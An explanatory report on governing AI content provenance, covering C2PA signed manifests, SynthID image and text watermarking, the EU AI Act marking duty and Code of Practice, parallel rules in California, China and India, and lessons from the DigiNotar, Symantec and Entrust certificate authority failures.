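# Governing content provenance across competing AI developers and open models

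## How content is marked, and who has to cooperate

Content provenance is information about the origin of a piece of content and how people or software have changed it. A newspaper byline is provenance, and so is the date a camera writes into a photo file. In discussions of AI, the term mostly refers to software-readable records and signals that let people find out whether an AI system was used to make or change an image, recording or passage of text.

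Several systems for marking content are already in wide use. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and OpenAI, publishes an open standard for signed records that accompany a file. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a signal in the content itself, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID marks on the company's images, alongside C2PA records. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID for text from the company's Claude models, in response to a European Union requirement to mark AI output, which took effect in August 2026.

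Provenance systems require cooperation among companies that otherwise compete. A record that one developer attaches is useful only if other developers' editing tools preserve it, platforms leave it in place and readers' software accepts the signature. Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model can omit the marking. The rules that could keep such a system working depend a good deal on how the marks work.

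### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature starts from a hash, a fixed-length number that software computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible in practice. To sign an image, a developer's software computes its hash and combines it with the developer's signing key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the hash. The developer can share the public key freely because it doesn't help anyone produce new signatures.

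This check shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these bytes, but not who the holder is. An impostor can generate a pair of keys in a second and publish the public one under OpenAI's name. To address this, a certificate authority (CA) checks the applicant and issues a certificate, which is a statement signed with the CA's own key that a given public key belongs to a given organisation, product or device.

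Someone has to vouch for the CA's key too. Often a higher authority has signed a certificate for the CA, forming a chain. Software that checks an image uses the developer's public key to check the signature on the image, the CA's public key to check the developer's certificate, and the higher authority's public key to check the CA's certificate. It stops when it reaches a trust anchor, a certificate that it accepts without further proof. The published set of trust anchors is the trust list. If the chain ends anywhere else, the software won't trust the signature, even if it is mathematically valid.

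The system of keys, certificates, authorities and rules is called public key infrastructure (PKI). Web browsers have long used one to check a site's identity. C2PA uses the same certificate format but has its own trust list.

### Manifests, watermarks, fingerprints and logs

C2PA's signed record is called a manifest in the technical documents and a Content Credential in public. C2PA (2025) divides it into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. The assertions are statements about the file, such as which tool created it or how it was later edited. The claim ties the assertions together, and the signer signs the claim. Every manifest must include one assertion that lists the actions performed on the file and another, the hard binding, that contains a hash of the content. The hard binding prevents someone from attaching one picture's manifest to another picture.

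The hash used for the hard binding changes completely whether a platform shrinks a picture to fit a phone or a forger repaints a face in it. According to C2PA, validation establishes that the manifest is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a signer on a known trust list. It does not establish that the manifest's assertions are true, so how far to believe them depends on how far one trusts the signer.

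A watermark is part of the content itself. For images, Gowal and colleagues describe using two neural networks. An encoder makes slight changes to the finished image, and a decoder later checks for them. The designers want the changes to be invisible, survive ordinary handling and carry a useful number of bits, but each aim makes the others harder to achieve. In practice the hidden message is short, and might identify the provider or give a reference number for a fuller record kept elsewhere.

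Fingerprinting software leaves the file unchanged. It computes a "soft" hash from the content, which stays the same or nearly the same after small edits, and looks for a match in a database. Different pictures can have matching soft hashes, so a person has to check the results. A provider can also log everything its system produces and search the log on request. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) mention this option for text and note its drawback, that the provider must store every user's interactions.

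| Method | Usually survives | Usually fails after | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Copying the file unchanged | Screenshots, re-encoding, conversion to another format, deliberate stripping | Who signed, which tools and edits the signer listed, whether anything has changed since |
| Watermark | Compression, resizing and screenshots; light editing of text | Skilled removal; for text, paraphrase or translation | That a particular provider's system probably handled the content |
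| Fingerprint | Loss of all metadata, small edits | Larger edits | That a similar item is in the database |
| Provider's log | Loss of all metadata | Heavy rewriting, deletion of the log | That the provider's system once produced a matching item, if the provider agrees to look |

Developers combine the methods because their weaknesses differ. A manifest holds detailed information but is easily lost, while a watermark holds little but is harder to remove. If the watermark contains a reference number and someone has stored a copy of the manifest under that number, software can recover the manifest for a picture that has lost its metadata. Young, Vaughan and colleagues recommend this pairing in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a study for Microsoft. They also recommend that public checking tools show only a valid manifest or a watermark that leads back to one. They consider a watermark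 by itself open to forgery, and would leave fingerprints to investigators who can examine each match by hand. They expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat all three methods.

### How SynthID-Text marks a passage

Text is the hardest content to mark because it often has no file to attach a manifest to and no pixels to adjust, so the mark has to go in the choice of words.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. In Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" would fit after "The weather today was cold and", and the random draw determines which one appears. SynthID-Text, introduced by Dathathri and colleagues, replaces this random draw with one that the holder of a secret key can reconstruct later.

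1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key. The result is a seed.
2. From the seed it computes a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a fresh set of scores for each round of a tournament.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, eight of them for a tournament of three rounds, and pairs them off. The token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss breaks ties.
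4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token of the text.

The candidates come from the model's own probabilities, so unlikely tokens rarely enter the tournament. With two candidates per match, each token wins, averaged over seeds, exactly as often as the model would have chosen it without the watermark. Google compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses from its Gemini chatbot in live traffic. The rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

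A detector needs the text and the key, and has no need of the model. It recomputes the scores that each token had in its place and averages them. For a passage of *T* tokens and a tournament of *m* rounds, with *g* for a score, *x* for a token and *r* for a seed:

Score = (1/*mT*) × the sum of *g*ₗ(*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ) over all tokens *t* and all rounds *l*

Unmarked text averages about one half because whoever wrote it chose the words without using the key. Marked text averages somewhat more, and the detector reports a mark when the average exceeds a set threshold.

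How far the expected score exceeds 1/2 depends on how much choice the model had. In a tournament of one round, let *c* be the probability that two draws from the model give the same token. If they do, the match has no effect and the winner's expected score is 1/2. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have 0, so its expected score is 3/4. The overall expected score is therefore 1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only acceptable next word is "Mathematica", so *c* is practically 1 and the expected score is practically 1/2.

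Length matters because chance also affects the average score, and its effect shrinks as the text gets longer. With one round, the average for unmarked text of *T* tokens has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*T*). If *c* is 0.7, the expected score of marked text is 0.575, which is 0.075 above the expected score of unmarked text. Over 25 tokens the standard deviation is 0.1, larger than that difference. Over 400 tokens it is 0.025, a third of the difference. Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 rounds, which draws more evidence from each token, although later rounds add less because earlier ones leave less choice between tokens.

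Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured the effect using the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. With the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages, it found 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. On computer code it did little better than guessing, and more than a quarter of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. These figures may understate what Google or Anthropic can do, because Nemecek and colleagues scored passages by the plain average, although the open-source release also includes a trained detector, and no company has disclosed the settings it uses. But a better detector would not remove the dependence on passage length and on the model's freedom to choose its words, which is inherent in the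 method.

### One image and the parties who handle it

Suppose someone asks developer A's generator for a picture of a flooded street, crops and brightens it in developer B's editor, and posts it on a social platform, where a stranger sees it on a phone.

Developer A has to write a manifest with an assertion that a generative AI system created the picture, and sign it with a key whose certificate leads to a trust anchor that the others accept. A should also add a trusted time-stamp to show that the signature was made before the certificate expired. If A wants the record to survive the loss of the metadata, it must also embed a watermark before computing the hash, because the watermark alters the pixels. It then has to deposit a copy of the manifest in a repository that other companies can query.

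Cropping breaks the match between A's hash and the picture. B's editor therefore has to check A's manifest on import because, as C2PA explains, the finished file does not usually contain the original picture, so nobody can recompute A's hash later. The editor records the result, keeps A's manifest inside the new one as an "ingredient", lists its own edits, hashes the new picture and signs with B's key. A later reader can still verify A's signature on the old manifest, but has to trust B that the manifest belonged to the picture B started from. If B's editor does not follow the standard, the saved picture will have a manifest that no longer matches, or none.

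The platform makes smaller and more compressed copies for different screens, and each copy breaks B's hash. To preserve the record, the platform has to validate the upload before converting it, then either sign a new manifest that declares the conversion or use the watermark to find the stored manifest. It also has to show the result to users. Platforms do this inconsistently. The AI Incident Database reproduces a Washington Post test in which reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials, to eight platforms. None kept the data, and only YouTube displayed any indication of the video's origin. In March 2026 the publication Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

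Some of these failures happened even though both companies had a marking policy. IPTC, the standards body for press metadata, looked at images from Meta's AI tool, which carried an AI tag in an IPTC metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they were not reading that field. Better cryptography would not fix this, because the platform still has to read the field that the developer uses.

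Someone viewing content on a phone needs software that validates the manifest and explains the result. Google Photos does this under the heading "How this was made", where it lists the companies that signed the manifest, most recent first. To check a watermark, the viewer needs a detector, and the provider that holds the key decides who may use one.

### AI-made, authentic or unmarked

Provenance systems can mark content as made or altered by AI, or as an authentic recording from a camera or microphone. Deceivers want to strip AI marks and add camera signatures to fakes, so AI marks have to be hard to remove and camera signatures hard to forge. People often treat one claim as the reverse of the other, and Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks that exploit this confusion, such as planting an AI mark on genuine footage to discredit it.

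AI marks and camera signatures also prove less than they appear to. An AI mark on a text shows only that a model probably contributed to it. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish a passage Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. A camera's signature covers only what reached the sensor, so a photograph of a fake image on a screen can still carry a valid signature.

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, argue for sorting media by whether they have verifiable proof of how they were made, rather than into "AI" and "not AI". They cite research on an "implied truth effect", in which people assume unlabelled content is real when only synthetic content is labelled. Google's Pixel 10 phones therefore sign every JPEG photo from the built-in camera app. This makes sense for cameras, but for years to come most genuine photographs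 will lack such proof. C2PA says it does not want to create a second class of media, yet it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust content without credentials.

A missing mark does not show whether AI generated the content, because it has many possible causes. The generator may never have added a mark, or an editor or platform may have stripped it. The passage may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds causes specific to its own service, such as older models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark at unusual sampling settings. The checker may also have used the wrong detector. Each provider has its own keys, so a search for Claude's mark will find nothing in text from Gemini. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no mark.

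A missing AI label is weak evidence that an image is genuine. Suppose half the images in a feed are AI-made and the platform never labels a genuine photo by mistake. At the 67% labelling rate that Indicator's audit measured on LinkedIn and Pinterest, an unlabelled image still has a one-in-four chance of being AI-made. At Instagram's rate, the chance is 46%, compared with 50% before checking for a label. Indicator's test images all came from the tools of three large companies. In a feed that also contains images from generators that don't mark their output, a missing label would be even weaker evidence.

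## What the law requires of developers

Some generators leave their output unmarked because no one required their developers to mark it. Several large markets now do. China introduced a requirement in September 2025, India in February 2026 and the European Union in August 2026. California's legislature chose the same August date for its own law. Of the four, only the EU requires a hidden mark in plain text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email.

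### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to providers. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must ensure that their system's synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and that people can detect them as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat these as two duties, so a provider that adds a watermark without making a detector available has not complied. Both duties apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the system. A company that retrains another firm's system and releases the result under its own name also becomes a provider.

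The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) nevertheless expects national authorities to use the Guidelines as their main reference.

Providers do not have to mark source code, single words, image captions or messages that pass between machines without a person seeing them. They also do not have to mark "standard editing", which the Commission says includes spellchecking, noise reduction and red-eye removal. But they must mark summaries, and photos from which an AI system has removed a person in a way that changes the meaning.

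The Commission's examples of exempt editing include AI translation. This leaves a gap, because translation usually destroys a text watermark. Someone can generate a marked article in English, have a second system translate it into Polish, and publish a text with no mark. On the Commission's reading, the provider of the second system does not have to mark the translation.

Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks, and suggests that marks could help the largest platforms meet their separate duties on disinformation under the Digital Services Act. But preserving marks remains voluntary under the AI Act, even though it was the step that failed most visibly when reporters at Indicator and the Washington Post posted marked content to social media.

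Businesses and public bodies that use a generator professionally are "deployers". Article 50(4) requires them to tell people when content is a deepfake, or when AI wrote text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text needs no such disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to make systems already on the market before August comply. That covered most of the generators then in use. The grace period has expired, as Jarovsky (2026) noted on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Nobody has to mark output generated before 2 August, so a large stock of unmarked AI content will remain in lawful circulation.

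The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, except where one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Commission's AI Office handles those cases, which include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain. National enforcement is only beginning. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Poland's AI office started work on 28 October 2026 and was the first national body of its kind in the EU to be fully set up.

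### The four tests

Article 50(2) requires a provider's marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Guidelines and the EU Code give working definitions of these terms.

A solution is effective if people can get the detector's result and understand it. It is reliable if the detector can tell the provider's output from other content when nobody has altered the material. It is robust if the detector can still do so after ordinary or hostile alteration. The Code's examples of ordinary alteration include cropping, taking screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and rescanning a picture. Hostile alteration includes removing a mark or copying it onto something else. A solution is interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems, whichever marking technique each uses.

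Signatories of the Code must measure their detectors' error rates, both on their own marked output and on other content, and show that the rates are low, but the Code sets no maximum for either. Two companies could both say they had passed even if one's detector wrongly flagged one unmarked text in a hundred and the other's one in ten thousand. There are no agreed benchmarks yet, so providers test against their own.

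The feasibility clause further relaxes the tests. The Commission treats feasibility as an objective matter, so a provider can't argue that a method is infeasible because it has too few engineers of its own. But it can cite the method's cost, which the Act lists as a separate consideration. Providers don't have to adopt experimental techniques, but they do have to keep up as accepted practice improves. The clause matters a great deal for text, because no current watermark reliably survives paraphrasing, which the Code lists as an ordinary alteration.

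### What the EU Code adds

The Act leaves the choice of technique open, but the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) narrows it by requiring signatories to mark most content in two layers. The first is metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, with a digital signature and a time-stamp. The second is an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and a provider can't rely on them alone. Signatories must also try to preserve the metadata marks on files that users put into their systems, and must not offer tools for removing marks.

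The Code makes two exceptions to the two-layer rule. AI systems inside physical products whose output stays within the product, such as a car's navigation system, need only one layer. Free-form text needs only a watermark because it has nowhere to store metadata. Text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web page still needs both layers, although only the watermark will survive when someone copies the text out.

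The Code exempts very short text from watermarking but requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It states that the watermark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. Tests by Nemecek and colleagues suggest that a provider can follow the Code and still produce many short texts whose watermarks its own detector would miss. To account for this, the Code lets signatories give only verified experts access to detectors for free-form text.

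Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The benefit is mostly procedural. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have found the Code adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* dates their decisions to 8 and 9 July 2026. Since then, a signatory can expect authorities to focus on whether it follows the Code, and they may consider its adherence when setting a fine. The Commission expects a provider that hasn't signed to compare its own measures with the Code's and explain how those measures satisfy the law. That provider can also expect more requests for information.

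Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects the Code to become the main reference point for these assessments. If so, a company that declines to sign gains little freedom, because authorities will assess its system against largely the same measures.

### How the drafts changed

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking without specifying them. It also required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary" (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes these as a fallback for content such as text, for which metadata and watermarks might both be unreliable.

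The second draft, from March 2026, called for secured metadata plus a watermark and made fingerprinting and logging optional, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice*. The draft also made a publicly readable watermark mandatory for audio, images and video. The final version, published on 10 June, requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and the publicly readable watermark is only one of several ways to do so.

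The final Code also eased the terms for providers that want to use other techniques. HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), written in March, described a draft that required them to prove equal performance on independently verified benchmarks. The final version accepts documented internal testing until recognised benchmarks exist, subject to review by the authorities. This leaves room for better methods, but the first evidence for a new method will come from the company that wants to use it.

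### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. It also includes Lufthansa, Barcelona's provincial council and many small software firms.

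Several large developers are missing from the provider list, among them xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe and Stability AI. The list includes the computer maker Lenovo but none of the leading Chinese AI laboratories, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot.

These companies have the same legal duty as the signatories if they offer generators in the EU. Some mark their output anyway, including Adobe, which helped found C2PA. But they haven't publicly committed to marking in two layers, providing a free detector or meeting the February 2027 deadline. The lack of these commitments matters most for the Chinese laboratories, several of which release open-weight models that other companies build into their own products.

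### California, China and India

The other three regimes differ from the EU's in what they cover and in how much they ask of platforms.

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of developers' duties | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Developers covered | Providers of any size | Those with more than 1 million monthly users | Online services that generate content for the public | Online services that let users make synthetic media |
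| Content | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, images, video | Audio, images, video, text, virtual scenes | Realistic audio, images and video |
| Hidden mark | Any technique that passes the four tests; usually two layers under the Code | Developer, system and version, time, unique identifier | Metadata with AI status, provider's name or code, content number | Metadata or a similar mechanism with a unique identifier, where feasible |
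| Visible label | From deployers, for deepfakes and some text | Developers must offer users the option | Required where content could mislead the public | Required |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Large ones must look for provenance data and show it, from 2027 | Must check metadata and label posts | Largest must ask users, check their answers and label posts |

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Developers must include a hidden disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is feasible, and offer a free tool that detects it. The required details would not fit in a short watermark, but the law allows the disclosure to link to a permanent web page that lists them. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

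AB 853 extends the law beyond developers. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and sites that host downloadable generators also have duties. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of recording where a genuine photo came from. Unlike Article 50, California's law regulates platforms, but it does not cover text.

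The federal government has tried to curb state AI laws in general. A budget bill included a moratorium on such laws until the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so displacing California's law would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

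China's labelling measures come with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which prescribes the format of the hidden label. A metadata field named "AIGC" holds a code for whether the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated, as well as the identity of the service that produced it and a content number. The standard also requires the height of visible lettering on an image to be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side, and it allows an audio label to be a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Users can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months.

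Chinese platforms have to read the metadata of uploaded files. If the metadata marks a file as AI-generated, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If that mark is missing but the uploader declares AI use, the label says the content may be AI-generated. If the only evidence is traces of generation the platform itself detects, the label says the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The platform then writes its own name or code and a content number into the file. The different labels let viewers distinguish a provider's record from a platform's guess, which simpler schemes don't.

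India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amendment covers synthetic media that look or sound real, and exempts routine editing done in good faith. A service that lets people create such media must label the media prominently and embed provenance information that identifies the service, and it may not let users remove either. Social media companies with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. A company that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post, which could cost a large platform more than a fixed fine.

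### One file under four laws

Developer A, whose generator made the picture of a flooded street, could produce a single file for all four markets. It would add a visible label to the picture for China and India, then embed a watermark and write the Chinese metadata field. Finally, it would sign a manifest containing the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier.

Putting the visible label on every picture would be a commercial problem, because customers in Europe and California would get writing on their pictures that their own laws do not require developers to add. A large developer will probably make regional versions instead, but someone in Paris could still send an unlabelled picture to someone in Mumbai, where the label is required.

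When the file reaches a Chinese platform that follows the rules, the platform adds its own details to the metadata, so the file no longer matches the hash in A's manifest. Unless the platform signs a new manifest, European software will report that someone has altered the picture since A signed it. The warning would be accurate, but it would look the same as a warning about tampering.

California, China and India all call for a number or code that identifies the item or the service behind it. The European Commission holds that marking should not process information about the person who created the content. A single identifier can meet all of these demands if it points only to the generator and the file, but linking it to a user's account would conflict with the Commission's position.

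The four regimes also give people different reasons to believe a mark. The EU Code calls for a digital signature but does not specify whose certificates count. IPTC argues that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code never names it. If so, C2PA's trust list becomes Europe's in practice, even though no EU body chose it. California refers to industry standards and to the developer's own detector, so users there mostly have to trust the developer.

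China's standard reserves space for data that protects the label's integrity but does not require a signature. Anyone with a metadata editor can add a false AIGC field to a genuine photograph. The safeguard is a legal ban on forging labels, which works best against people the Chinese authorities can reach. India prescribes no signature format either, so a developer could meet both countries' rules without a certificate. In Europe, a developer would struggle to call its signature interoperable if other companies' software rejected the certificate behind it, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides which certificates that software should accept.

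## What the web learned from failed certificate authorities

On the web, browser makers decide which certificates software should accept. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, which sets conditions for certificate authorities and maintains a trust list, known on the web as a root store. They adopted many of their current rules in response to failures by particular authorities.

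### Why any authority can vouch for any site

When someone opens their bank's website, the site sends its certificate and the browser checks it. The name in the certificate has to match the address, the current date has to fall within the certificate's lifetime, and the chain of signatures has to end at a trust anchor in the root store. The browser may also check whether the CA has revoked the certificate. If every check passes, the page opens without a warning.

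None of these checks depends on which CA the bank chose, so the browser would accept a certificate for the bank's address from any CA in the store, even one the bank has never heard of. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) points out that a malicious CA can therefore, in theory, impersonate any website. A typical copy of Firefox held about 100 root certificates, according to *DTKI* (2014), a proposal for a web without trusted authorities. Users can't be expected to know who holds them all.

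A system like this is as strong as its weakest authority. Suppose a root store contains 100 authorities, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious failure in any year. The chance that all of them get through the year is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 61%. So the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The chance that at least one authority fails over five years is 92%. Halving either the failure rate or the number of authorities would cut the yearly chance to about 22%. The 0.5% yearly failure rate for each authority is only an illustration, and real failures are not fully independent. Authorities that share software or a supplier may fail together, which makes years with failures less common but increases the number of authorities that fail in those years.

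Limiting what each certificate authority (CA) can vouch for would also reduce the risk. *F-PKI* (2021) proposes that browsers trust some CAs more than others for certain domain names, for example by preferring a country's own CAs for addresses under that country's domain. Major browsers have not adopted the scheme, and a fraudulent certificate from any accepted CA still passes the chain check.

### DigiNotar

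In the summer of 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, to spy on people in Iran. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack in *Black Tulip*, a report for the Dutch interior ministry. They worked for Fox-IT, a security company DigiNotar had called in.

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet, but by 1 July the intruder had tunnelled to them through other machines on the company's network. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers, and identified 531 false certificates. It could not determine how many more there were because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers, where the intruder had tampered with them.

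DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine check that compared certificates with the company's records. It revoked the false certificates it could find and brought in a security firm, but it did not promptly tell customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, puts this failure first among its criticisms.

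DigiNotar had missed a certificate that was valid for any address ending in google.com. From 4 August someone used it on a large scale in Iran, probably by corrupting the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones. People who typed Gmail's address reached the attacker's server. Most of their browsers showed no warning because the certificate led back to DigiNotar, which was in the root store.

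Some browsers queried DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still valid. The server reported that it was, because it treated every certificate as valid unless DigiNotar had revoked it, and DigiNotar did not know this one existed. The server logged these queries from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers sent no queries. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates on a list of known valid ones.

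The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had rejected the certificate, even though its chain was valid, because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites, a protection few other websites had.

Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar altogether. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons: DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the false certificates, nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year another CA, Comodo, had also issued false certificates, but it reported them immediately and Mozilla kept it on the list.

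Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government believed the part of the company that issued them was safe. The government withdrew that assessment after an audit. According to Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad*, the interior minister told citizens not to log in to government websites until the sites had new certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, three weeks after the first public warning.

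### Symantec

Symantec was much harder to remove. Its brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, and it accounted for more than 30% of valid web certificates in January 2015.

In September 2015 Google learned of a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. According to SecurityWeek, it came from Thawte and turned up in a public log of certificates. Thawte's owner, Symantec, said it had been testing, and reported 23 such certificates covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more with "a few minutes of work" in the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

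A second investigation began in January 2017, after a post on a public Mozilla forum. In its March announcement, Google wrote that the number of questionable certificates had grown from a reported 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without properly supervising them. CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) quotes Symantec's strong objection to Google's plan. Google did not report any attack that used these certificates. It based its case on Symantec's poor supervision and slowness to disclose what it knew.

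After months of public argument, Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a phased removal. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the three steps:

- Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017.
- Chrome 66, released in April 2018, also rejected those from before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest.
- Chrome 70, released in October 2018, rejected the rest.

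Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in a deal that PortSwigger's *Product-wide ban on Symantec certificates halted after major websites fail to act* puts at $950 million.

### Entrust

Entrust lost browsers' trust without a break-in or any certificate known to carry a false identity. In early 2024 it learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The rules gave it five days to revoke them. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that Entrust at first kept issuing certificates with the same fault and declined to revoke the old ones. It argued that the omission had no effect on security and that revocation would hurt its customers, and it proposed changing the rule. After public criticism it agreed to revoke the certificates, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of them.

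Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) described Entrust's six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google requires a certificate authority to bring users more value than risk, and it concluded that Entrust no longer did. Chrome would reject any certificate that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, and Mozilla set its cutoff at 30 November. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) explained that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

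Root programmes can rarely observe how a CA would behave in an emergency, so they have to judge it by how it handles harmless mistakes. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024) reports that Entrust's chief executive told customers the events had no security implications. That may well be true of the missing link, but a company that can't replace 26,668 certificates in five days for a clerical error could not do so after a break-in either. Sectigo, another CA, acquired Entrust's public certificate business, according to the forum thread *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025).

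### Common rules and public reports

Root programmes can hold certificate authorities (CAs) to a common standard because the CA/Browser Forum, a body of CAs and browser makers, publishes one. Its Baseline Requirements specify how a CA must check that an applicant controls a domain, what a certificate must contain and how the CA protects its keys. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 197* (2017), a change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and a majority of those cast by browser makers. Neither group can impose a rule on the other through the Forum, although each browser maker can add conditions of its own.

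Outside auditors check whether a CA follows the standard. Audits can catch weak procedures, but they may miss individual certificates, as Symantec's own reviews did in 2015. An audit also covers a limited period, and an intruder needs only a few days.

Mozilla also expects CAs to report their mistakes in a public database, where anyone can question them. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, counted 136 incidents that were open at some point between 1 January and 20 May 2024. Of these, 50 involved errors in certificates that name a vetted organisation, and another 25 involved late revocation.

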